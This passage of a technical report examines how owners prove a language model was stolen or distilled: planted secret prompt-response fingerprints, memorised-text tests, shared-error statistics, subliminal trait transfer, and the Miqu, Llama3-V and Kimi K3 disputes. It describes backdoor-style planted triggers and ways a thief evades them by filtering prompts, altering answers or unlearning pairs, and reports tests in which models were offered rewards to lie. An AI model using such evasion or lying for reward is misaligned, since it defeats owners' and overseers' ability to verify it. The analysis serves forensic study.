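A thief who runs the stolen model as a service can read every prompt before it reaches the model and change any answer before the investigator sees it. Planted responses to strange prompts tend to survive further training better than responses to natural ones, but strange prompts are also easier for the thief to filter out. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) adds that fixed replies can reveal that someone is running a test.

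One way around this is to have the model memorize ordinary text instead of a fixed reply. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) train the owner's model on 100 news articles. A model usually finds a text it has memorized more probable than slightly reworded versions of it. The investigator measures this difference in the suspect model, then subtracts the same difference measured in a reference model, which the owner trained on other articles from the same collection. If the result is large, the suspect has probably memorized the article.

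Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 5 per cent of articles the model had not seen would count as memorized. On unaltered copies of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the test counted 97 to 100 per cent of the planted articles as memorized. The prompts would be hard to filter, because by a standard measure they looked more natural than two public collections of ordinary instructions. But the owner should plant unpublished text, because a rival might legitimately have trained on public news articles.

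EverTracer, like the training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues, works only if the suspect service scores text that the investigator supplies. *KinGuard* (2026) describes a similar method that needs only the text the suspect generates. The owner trains its model on private stories about family relationships, gives the suspect the beginning of each story, and measures how closely the continuation matches the original. Relying on generated text makes the test easier to run, but it also lets the thief tamper with the answers.

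*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) assumes that the thief controls the whole service and may share what it learns with others. An owner that sues has to reveal at least one secret pair in public. A thief could then train the model to forget that pair, or use it to work out how the owner made the others, so the owner's next lawsuit might fail.

One remedy is to keep part of the secret outside the model. A registration authority generates a 32-character key and uses it to create an encoder, a program that turns ordinary passages into coded ones. The owner trains its model to recover the original passages from the coded ones, along with extra symbols used to correct errors. In a dispute, a judge sends coded passages to the suspect service and checks whether the answers are close enough to the originals, so the test can tolerate some tampering. A thief who has seen a few coded passages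 with their originals still lacks the key, and making the model forget those pairs should not destroy its general ability to decode.

Xiong and colleagues tested their own method and report that it recognized all 12 models under more than ten kinds of attack. In the same tests, they report, the success rate of earlier methods fell to zero when the attacker made the model forget pairs or altered its answers. Error correction can't help if the service refuses to answer, and coded passages look nothing like an ordinary customer's request.

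### Telling theft from distillation

Most of these methods are meant to show that one model is a copy of another, but an accuser also has to rule out distillation. If the owner's public service never gave the planted response, a student model trained on the service's ordinary answers would have had no example of it to learn from. De Muri, Vero and colleagues found in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) that hidden responses to rare triggers mostly did not pass to a distilled student, even one from the same model family, although some can be designed to do so.

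An owner can strengthen this argument in advance by searching its logs to confirm that no customer ever sent the secret prompts, or by blocking those prompts on its public service while leaving the marks in the weights. Blocking them also helps rule out forwarding, because a rival that passed the prompts to the owner's service would not get the planted replies back. If the owner and the rival built on the same open-weight model, marks the owner added afterwards would appear only in the owner's version.

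The invented example at the beginning of the report started with probabilities of 2 per cent for theft, 38 for distillation and 60 for independent development. If the suspect gives at least two planted replies in ten, and distillation cannot pass the marks on, the probabilities in the table above raise the probability of theft to 99.7 per cent. If a distilled model has a 1 per cent chance of picking up enough marks to give that many planted replies, the probability of theft rises only to about 82 per cent. When coincidence is this unlikely, the strength of the case depends almost entirely on how sure the owner can be that the marks stayed out of the public answers.

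*The Shape of Ownership* describes training a model to organize its conclusions in particular ways when it answers natural questions in a chosen field, then testing for the pattern over many answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) similarly spreads the owner's signature over replies to many ordinary-looking questions. The marks in these recent proposals should be harder to remove because they do not depend on a few secret prompt-response pairs. But if the public service used the marked model, customers would receive answers containing the pattern, and a student model trained on those answers might learn it. Rare secret responses are therefore better for distinguishing theft from distillation, even though they are easier to remove.

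Failing to find the marks is much weaker evidence than finding them. The thief may have removed them or taken the weights before the owner planted them.

### The Miqu leak

In January 2024, a marked copy of a commercial model leaked. According to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face around 28 January, and a link appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan the same day. The model did well on public tests, and people were soon asking who had made it.

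Several clues pointed to Mistral. The posting gave the same prompt format that Mistral's models use, and some users guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". According to Dataconomy (2024), one user found that Miqu's answers matched those of Mistral Medium, even in their Russian phrasing. Mistral had not published the weights of Mistral Medium.

None of this proved that Miqu was Mistral's model. Anyone can adopt a prompt format or choose a suggestive name. The matching answers were better evidence, but a model distilled from Mistral Medium might also have picked up its phrasing. The test by Zhu and colleagues later linked Miqu's public weights to Llama 2-70B, but many companies had built models on Llama 2.

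Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". He said Mistral had retrained that model from Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. This agrees with the weight comparison and explains why the copy was related to Meta's model. Mensch had little reason to invent an embarrassing leak, so his statement is strong evidence of where Miqu came from.

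He did not say what the watermark was or whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer. It may have been a planted fingerprint, a text watermark or something else, so the case isn't evidence that planted marks work in practice. The case does illustrate why an owner might want a different mark in each customer's copy, since the owner could then use the mark to identify whose copy had leaked. The owner could not tell from the mark how the copy got out, and Miqu came from a customer that had received the model legitimately.

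## Shared errors and convergent training

An owner that planted no secret responses can still examine the mistakes its model makes by accident. Teachers catch copying this way when two pupils hand in the same odd wrong answers. Applied to models, the argument runs as follows:

1. Correct answers coincide because they are correct, so they are poor evidence of copying.
2. A question has many wrong answers, so two models with no connection should rarely choose the same one.
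3. Two models that share many mistakes therefore have a connection, and the later one is probably a copy.

The last step does not follow even if both premises hold, because a distilled student, or a second model built on the same base, would also have a connection. The second premise is the bigger problem, because researchers who compared the mistakes of hundreds of models found that models from different companies share many of them.

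### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option:

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
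| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong choices | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

These averages include some related models, but that explains only part of the agreement. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60 per cent of their joint errors. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimates of Kim and colleagues imply about 74 per cent, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. Leading models made by an owner and a rival are therefore likely to share many mistakes.

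Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 stood out for how often they made the same errors. Both were wrong on about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those, or all but about four of some 3,100. By comparison, two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. Coincidence is a poor explanation for such close agreement, but shared weights, forwarded prompts or a leaderboard that recorded one model's answers twice could each have produced it.

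Other tests show the same pattern. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, yet all 37 models chose the same one on one question, and 36 of them did on six more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

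*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level questions. GPT-4.1 and the smallest Claude were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 made the same choice as the middle model on 10 of their 14 shared errors, and as the largest on 6 of 12. Randomly reassigning the wrong answers produced agreement rates of 31, 38 and 27 per cent respectively, so the first two results are well above chance, while the third could be luck. The samples are tiny, but the models come from two competing companies.

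Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers that were marked wrong. All four models missed six of Ding's 46 questions, and on one of those they all answered D where the answer key gave B. If the key was wrong, the models agreed because they were right, and the first premise applies. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models departed from a reference table on writing systems in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.94, and attributes this to shared training material. But the paper also acknowledges that historians could reasonably disagree with some entries in the table. An investigator should therefore check the answer key before counting errors.

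### What to expect from unrelated models

If two models each got 20 per cent of 10,000 four-option questions wrong, and their errors were random, both would be wrong on 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 400 questions. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of those, or about 133. This number would typically vary by 11 or 12 in either direction by chance. Finding 430 matching wrong answers would be 26 standard deviations above expectation, and an investigator might take that as proof of theft.

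The calculation treats every question as equally hard and every wrong option as equally tempting. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy, with a 5 per cent chance of error for each model, and half are hard, with a 35 per cent chance. Each model is still wrong on 20 per cent overall, but both are now wrong on

5,000 × 0.05² + 5,000 × 0.35² = 625 questions.

Suppose also that on each question, 80 per cent of the wrong answers go to one wrong option and 10 per cent go to each of the other two. When two unrelated models are both wrong, they then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, so they would share about 412 wrong answers.

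| What the investigator assumes about unrelated models | Both wrong | Same wrong option | How unusual 430 would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard questions, equally tempting options | 400 | 133 | 26 standard deviations |
| Questions of unequal difficulty | 625 | 208 | 16 standard deviations |
| Unequal difficulty and one tempting option | 625 | 412 | 1 standard deviation |

Nobody knows exactly how hard each question is or how tempting each option is, so the practical solution is to count the errors shared by unrelated models that are about as good as the two in dispute. Weaker models would be the wrong comparison, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. If the unrelated pairs share between 380 and 480 wrong answers, 430 is unremarkable for the disputed pair, but 1,500 shared errors, out of the 2,000 each model makes, would still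 need explaining.

Few such comparisons are available for frontier models, which also limits the output test of Nikolić and colleagues. If an investigator ranks the suspect and eight unrelated models by how many errors each shares with the owner's model, an innocent suspect will come first one time in nine.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for accuracy. It starts from the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. Averaged over all questions, this observed agreement is

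c_obs = average of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o),

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o. The agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)·u,

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and u is the average of 1 divided by the number of wrong options. The measure is then

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The measure is 0 for models that agree only as much as their accuracy would predict, and at most 1. When only the models' chosen answers are available, each chosen answer counts as having probability 1.

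In the example above, the two models are both right on 6,625 questions and share 430 wrong answers, so c_obs is 0.7055. The chance term is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.6533, which makes CAPA about 0.15. CAPA is positive here, even though 430 shared wrong answers is unremarkable for unrelated models, because its chance term spreads wrong answers evenly over the wrong options and doesn't account for which questions are hard. CAPA is useful for comparing pairs of models, but a value above zero doesn't show a common origin.

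Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to account for the trend. Tempting wrong answers might explain it, since more capable models could be better at ruling out implausible answers and so choose the same plausible wrong ones. Kim and colleagues mention this possibility too.

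Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct directly for wrong answers that attract many models. They ran 38 models on ten families of tests. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, then combined this with the pair's own error rates to calculate the agreement expected by chance. This should remove most of the ordinary agreement, but an excess remained. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.167 among the fifth of pairs whose everyday writing had the most similar patterns, and 0.086 among the least similar fifth. They measured similarity by how well a compression program could shrink the two models' texts together.

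Part of that excess may come from question difficulty, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate. The same formula would give an excess of about 0.05 for the unrelated models in the example. But difficulty alone would not easily explain the link with writing style, since the writing samples came from different prompts. The excess probably reflects something the models have in common.

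A uniform share is also too low a baseline for the most popular wrong answer, because the top option usually gets more than that even when models guess at random. *ADAGE* (2026) reports that the most popular wrong option on proverb questions attracted 65 per cent of 14 models' errors in Arabic, 62 per cent in Japanese and 53 per cent in Amharic, and compares these figures with 33 per cent for a uniform choice among three options. But when ten models guess among three options, the most popular one gets 49 per cent of the guesses on average, so the Amharic result is close to what guessing would produce. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* corrects for this by using a baseline of about 23 per cent of the answers for 37 models and nine wrong options, twice the uniform share.

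Comparisons of free text need equal care. An earlier paper argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind" because their answers to open-ended prompts are so alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Two poems about the sea will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported similarity to this effect, although some remained under a stricter comparison.

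### Why separately trained models err alike

The most obvious causes of shared errors and habits are shared public text and shared benchmarks. If thousands of web pages repeat a misconception, any model trained on them is likely to learn it. Developers also often write or buy training material that resembles the benchmarks, which favours the same habits in different developers' models.

Text written by other models spreads mistakes more directly. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares 13 models with DeepSeek-V3 by checking how often each would start its answer with the same token. Distillation moved a Llama-based student closer to its DeepSeek teacher by 0.10, although the two shared no weights. However, the closest group was models trained on one laboratory's shared data. A model trained on another model's text can even give that model's name as its own.

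Similar architectures seem to matter less. Goel and colleagues found signs that even using Mamba, an architecture quite unlike the standard one, may not make a model's errors much more distinctive. The trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes to it.

Some shared errors come from the format of the test. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose option D only about 15 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for an even spread, and still avoided it when the options were reordered. GPT-4.1 chose the same answer text in every ordering for only 56 per cent of the questions. If two unrelated models both avoid D, they will share some mistakes on questions where D is correct. Shuffling the options separately for each model would remove most of this effect.

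A more ambitious explanation is that good models become similar because they all describe the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they expected increasingly capable models to converge on a shared statistical representation of reality, even when their designs and training data differ. A representation here is the list of numbers a model calculates internally for an input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but reports no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

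Later tests have given the hypothesis less support. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found two reasons why larger models can score higher on measures such as CKA without being more alike. Larger models can represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises the score expected by chance, and deeper models have more layers from which to pick the best match. After the researchers corrected for both, the apparent convergence of the models' overall geometry largely disappeared. The models still matched on neighbours, meaning which inputs each model places closest to a given one.

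However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a best match over many layers can itself remove the trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. Agreement about neighbours might be enough to explain shared errors, since two models that both place a wrong answer very close to the right one are likely to confuse those answers in the same way. This link is plausible but unproven, and a rival that used it as a defence would still need to show that unrelated models make the errors in question.

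### Errors that still carry weight

A mistake that two models share is good evidence that they are related if unrelated models of equal skill hardly ever make it. Unrelated models often repeat popular misconceptions and pick the same tempting wrong answers on multiple-choice exams, so these errors are nearly worthless as evidence, however many an accuser collects.

Failures on particular tokens are more promising. The weights for tokens that never occur in training can keep their random starting values, as DePue found. A prompt containing such a token may make the model produce an unrelated word or nonsense. The output should depend partly on those random values, so a model that started from different values should be unlikely to produce the same one.

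If both models fail on the same token, that is weak evidence of theft. Companies sometimes adopt the same public token list and train on similar text, so the same tokens may be rare in both models' training data. The investigator should first measure how often unrelated models with that token list produce the same output when given the token, then compare the outputs of the two models in question. Models built on the same base model would also both inherit its failures. A thief could repair the failures with further training or block the tokens.

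Shared mistakes on data that the owner never published can be even stronger evidence, because a rival could not have learned them from the web or a public benchmark. Some will be the owner's own labelling errors, which act as accidental fingerprints. However, the owner must be able to show that its public service did not reveal the material and that no supplier sold the same data to the rival.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

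A dispute in 2024 involved errors of this kind. At the end of May, three developers released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Within days, users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. Both were built on Meta's Llama 3, so some resemblance was to be expected.

The accusation and the MiniCPM team's reply appeared in a Hugging Face discussion titled *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*. The user who started it pointed out that the two models had the same structure and that their code differed mainly in variable names. Llama3-V's token list also included special tokens that the MiniCPM team had added. The team then found that Llama3-V's weights ran on MiniCPM's code with the parameters renamed. This was strong evidence of copied code and design, but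 a developer could copy both and still train its own weights.

The stronger evidence was that Llama3-V could read characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts of the Warring States period (475–221 BC). MiniCPM's makers had trained their model to do this but had not announced the ability. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), researchers had spent months scanning and labelling the characters, and had not made the data public.

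The team tested several Llama 3-based models on 1,000 images of these characters. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave exactly the same answer for 87 per cent of the images, while no other pair had any matches. MiniCPM made 194 mistakes and Llama3-V made 236, and they had 182 in common. If the mistakes had fallen at random, about 46 would have overlapped.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the two made the same mistake. If 182 is the number of images that both misread, then both read 752 correctly. The 87 per cent match covers about 870 images, so they gave the same wrong answer on about 118, or 65 per cent of their joint errors. That is close to the average on Helm, but each Helm question had only three wrong options, whereas a character-reading model can answer with any character in the script.

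The comparison still falls short of the standard in the previous sections because the other Llama 3 models couldn't read the characters at all. Their results show what happens without the ability, but not how often two independent readers would make the same mistakes. Any reader might misread damaged or similar-looking characters. There was no independent model of equal skill to test because nobody else had the data. The ability was therefore better evidence than the errors, which mainly made it harder to argue that the developers had assembled their own dataset.

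Distillation was also unlikely. To learn the characters from MiniCPM's answers, Llama3-V's developers would have needed suitable images and a reason to ask about a feature that MiniCPM's makers had not revealed. The MiniCPM team reported that the two models also made identical mistakes in a second unreleased feature, for operating websites. When the team added random noise to MiniCPM's weights, the results on the bamboo characters were almost the same as Llama3-V's. If Llama3-V were a copy of MiniCPM with slightly altered weights, that would explain why it made most of MiniCPM's mistakes plus some extra ones. The MiniCPM team ran all these tests itself on private images, but it uploaded a copy of Llama3-V's weights after the original page disappeared, so that others could examine them.

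On Sunday 2 June, ModelBest said the bamboo characters confirmed plagiarism. The two students conceded the same day that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. On Monday they apologized on X and said the model had been taken down. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) quotes Garg as regretting that they had not verified the work's originality and taking "full responsibility for what happened". It adds that the model had no link to Stanford's AI department. Christopher Manning, who directed the Stanford AI Lab, said he knew nothing about the model, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*.

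In their quoted remarks, the students concede a similar design and a failure to check, but they don't admit that anyone copied the weights. The technical evidence still makes copying by far the best explanation. MiniCPM's weights were public, as Qwen's were in the Pangu dispute, so the offence was passing off someone else's work rather than breaking in to steal it.

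## What distillation leaves in a model, and the dispute over Kimi K3

Distillation was an unlikely explanation for Llama3-V, but it is much more plausible when a rival has sent millions of prompts to the owner's service. The owner then needs to know which features a student model picks up from its teacher's answers, to avoid mistaking them for signs of theft.

### What a student can learn from text

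A student trained on the teacher's text sees which token the teacher picked at each position, but not the probabilities behind the choice. If the student had given that token a probability of q, training changes the student's weights to make −log q smaller. Over many answers, this amounts to reducing

−Σ p(t) log q(t),

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token t. The sum is smallest when the two agree on every token, so a student could in principle learn the teacher's exact probabilities from text alone. In practice it would need far too much text. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, the third will appear about once in 10,000 answers to the same prompt, and a rival that collects one answer per prompt will probably never see it there. The student has to fill the gaps from similar prompts, so it learns the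 teacher's common habits well and its rare ones badly.

Full log-probabilities would reveal all three values in a single reply. For a model like Llama-3-8B, each position would supply about 4,096 independent measurements instead of one choice of token, and the student could copy the teacher's relative probabilities even among tokens the teacher almost never uses. A company that distils its own model can train the student this way because it has the teacher's weights, but an outsider usually can't.

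### Marks that pass to a student

An owner can use the fact that common habits pass easily. A text watermark is one such habit. At each position, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count how many of n tokens, g, fall in the favoured half, and calculate

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4),

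the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text takes on part of the preference, and they called such text "radioactive". Even a faint preference becomes detectable in enough text. A student that favours the chosen half only 51 per cent of the time reaches a z of 2 in 10,000 tokens and 4 in 40,000.

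*How To Catch a Distilled Model* describes a more recent mark designed to survive distillation. The researchers chose hidden units in a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, that were active for between 1 and 50 per cent of tokens. They gave each unit a secret pattern that marked each of 256 random tokens as "up" or "down", then trained the teacher to make the "up" tokens slightly more probable and the "down" tokens slightly less probable whenever the unit was active. A penalty kept the teacher's other probabilities close to the original. To test a suspect model, they ran it on passages that activate the chosen units in the teacher and on passages that do not. They then checked whether its probabilities shifted between the two sets in the secret directions more than they did for 1,000 random patterns.

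The mark clearly transferred to a smaller Qwen model trained on the teacher's log-probabilities. When the student was trained on sampled text, as a rival's would be, the p-value was 0.012, or 0.035 after correcting for the unmarked teacher's tendencies, and neither met the test's threshold. The experiment used one small teacher and one student from the same family. The test also requires the suspect model's log-probabilities for hundreds of chosen tokens, which a commercial service would rarely supply.

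Such a mark can't distinguish theft from distillation by itself, but an owner could combine it with the secret responses to rare prompts described earlier, which mostly do not pass on:

| Suspect model | Mark spread through ordinary answers | Secret response to a rare prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen copy | Present | Present |
| Student trained on the owner's answers | Present, perhaps faintly | Absent |
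| Independent model | Absent | Absent |

The result in the second row would help the accused as well as the accuser, because it supports a rival that admits distillation but denies theft. A thief who had removed the secret responses would also produce this result, so the owner would need to know how well those responses survive attempts to remove them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

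In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger form of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers picked up the preference, although the lists did not mention owls. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model.

A short calculation shows why the starting model matters. Suppose that both models begin with the same weights and that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jₓδ, where Jₓ is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A training step that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

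Δ = η Σ JₓᵀJₓδ,

where η is the size of the step and the sum runs over the training inputs. Multiplying this by δ to see whether the two changes point the same way gives

δ·Δ = η Σ ‖Jₓδ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the inputs are about.

In a hypothetical model, the output for number lists is the sum of two weights, and the first weight also controls the model's fondness for owls. A teacher and a student start with the same weights. If making the teacher fonder of owls raises its first weight by 0.2, its output for number lists will be 0.2 higher than the student's. The student can match that output by raising both weights by 0.1, which also gives it half of the teacher's added fondness for owls. In a student with different starting values, the corresponding weights have different effects,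 so matching the teacher's output would not necessarily transfer the trait.

If a trait passes between two models through data unrelated to the trait, the models probably share a starting point. An owner could in principle test for this by giving its own model a harmless odd preference, having it write number lists, training the suspect model on them and checking whether the preference appears. The test would require the suspect's weights or a service that lets customers train the model. A shared open-weight base could also explain a positive result, just as it could explain matching weights. Heavy further training might weaken the effect by moving the suspect away from the shared starting point.

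### Why a model may give another model's name

The trait that has attracted the most public attention is the name a model gives itself. A student trained on transcripts in which the teacher states its name can learn to give the same name. A careful rival would delete or replace the name in the transcripts, but *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that this may not be enough.

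The experiment used 1,000 everyday questions, with answers from several commercial models. The researchers deleted every question or answer that mentioned a model or a laboratory, trained open models on the rest, and asked each of them 22 questions about its identity, eight times each. As a control, they trained the same models on answers written by people. For the base model OLMo-3-32B, the results were:

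| Source of the training answers | Share of replies claiming to be GPT | Share of replies claiming to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 54.0% |

The likely explanation is that OLMo had already learned from web text what Claude's answers look like and what their writer calls itself, so training on answers in Claude's style led it to use the name as well. Unlike the effect that Cloud and colleagues found, this one works between models with no common starting point. Two findings support this explanation. Pythia, whose training text predates most chatbot writing, did not pick up its teachers' names. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in caveman-style broken English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tested. In the third,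 DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the effect's 66 percentage points remained, so the content of the answers must matter too.

These figures suggest that the name is some evidence of training on Claude's style. OLMo was about 19 times as likely to call itself Claude after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers as after training on people's. A large instruction-tuned model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was about ten times as likely, at 40.3 per cent against 4.0 per cent. But a thousand answers were enough to produce the effect, and Claude's writing is now common on the public web. The absence of a name is even weaker evidence, since OLMo's answers hardly changed after training on GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers ran each version only once.

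The name a student model gives itself is also a poor guide to what else it may have learned. The Qwen model that called itself Claude 40 per cent of the time did not adopt Claude's position on politically sensitive questions about China. It described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers, while Claude hedged in all five of its answers.

Models often misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, tested 102 models with 56 short queries each and no hidden instructions. More than a third of the models gave another model's name at least once, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in 39 per cent of its answers. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports that after ChatGPT's release, almost any model trained as an assistant would claim to come from OpenAI, and that Claude has sometimes claimed to be Qwen or DeepSeek. A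 wrong name alone therefore doesn't prove distillation, since the same reasoning would implicate Anthropic.

### What Kimi K3 said about itself

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company described the 2.8-trillion-parameter model as its most capable and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Within days, a screenshot circulated in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which a significant share of K3's answers named Claude, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

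Greenblatt asked K3 about its identity in several different ways and put the same questions to a Qwen model and a GPT model. Neither called itself Claude in 48 attempts, so their true rate is at most about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Most of K3's Claude claims came from a single phrasing of the question, so its overall rate depends heavily on which phrasings an investigator includes. In an invented example, if one of six phrasings produced the name 60 per cent of the time and the others 2 per cent, the average would be about 12 per cent, and removing that one phrasing would reduce it to 2 per cent.

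He also wrote the start of K3's reply and let the model continue. In these tests K3 produced dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which the real Claude models never give for themselves. K3 therefore can't have learned to call itself that by imitating Claude's descriptions of itself, and an unaltered copy of Claude's weights presumably wouldn't do it either. Programmers use these names in code to select a model, and saved records of requests may also contain them. K3 could have picked them up from public code or from transcripts stored with their technical details, but these tests can't determine which.

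Another group of researchers tested K3 on 17 July. With no instructions, it called itself Kimi in six of ten answers and Claude in the other four. The sample was so small that the true rate of Claude answers could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent. When the researchers repeated the test on 20 July, K3 called itself Kimi all ten times, and none of 40 answers across four versions of the test named Claude. Moonshot had probably changed something in its service, such as a hidden instruction or a filter. It had not yet released the weights, so nobody outside the company could check whether the model itself had changed.

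Some of the "I am Claude" answers could also have come from Claude itself, if Moonshot's service was forwarding some requests to it, as Anthropic alleges it did for ten days. The odd version names suggest that at least some of the answers came from another model. Tests on the published weights would avoid this problem, because no service could forward the requests.

### Whether K3 contains a second character

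If K3 had learned a great deal from Claude, it might have learned to behave differently under Claude's name, with that behaviour ready to appear whenever the prompt called for it. The researchers who tested K3 on 17 July looked for this in seven models. They added one line to the prompt telling the model which assistant it was, and compared its behaviour with and without the line. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), changed a great deal. Kimi K3 did not, as these three habits of phrasing and punctuation illustrate:

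| Share of answers with | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GLM | GLM told it is Claude | Kimi | Kimi told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 12% | 42% | 11% | 11% |
| The word "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 28% | 69% | 56% | 48% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 54% | 93% | 95% | 92% |

When given Claude's name, GLM used more of Claude's characteristic phrases, but it also used far more long dashes, which Claude avoided in these tests. GLM seems to have learned a popular stereotype of Claude's writing. K3 accepted the name in only five of ten attempts, and its style barely changed.

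The researchers also offered each model a reward for telling a lie. GLM lied in roughly two-thirds of its answers with no instructions and in 22 per cent when told it was Claude. Any other assistant's name, or just the words "helpful assistant", also reduced the rate, to between 20 and 40 per cent, so the drop doesn't show that GLM learned honesty from Claude. K3 lied in at most 1 per cent of answers under every identity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both behaved much the same, so K3's honesty doesn't point to Claude as its teacher.

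Moonshot may have used Claude's answers, with their influence blending into K3's ordinary style, or there may have been little influence to find. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, partly because it compared K3 with Claude Sonnet, while Anthropic says most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to its larger Opus models. Distillation aimed at programming might also leave few traces in conversation, and the researchers chose the telltale phrases by hand. The result is evidence against K3 being a lightly disguised Claude, since Claude's style would then have been easy to bring out, but it neither confirms nor rules out distillation.

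### The White House claim and the fifteen days

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's most capable public model, Fable, to develop K3. As quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said the government had information that Moonshot had done this, and that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for switching between methods of access. He did not publish the information.

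Several AI experts quickly objected to the accusation, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). They called it "political" or "reckless", pointed out the lack of evidence and argued that nobody owns copyright in a model's output. The copyright argument concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded sarcastically to the claim that it had happened, saying the company had trained a new frontier model in just 15 days.

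The dates that matter are these:

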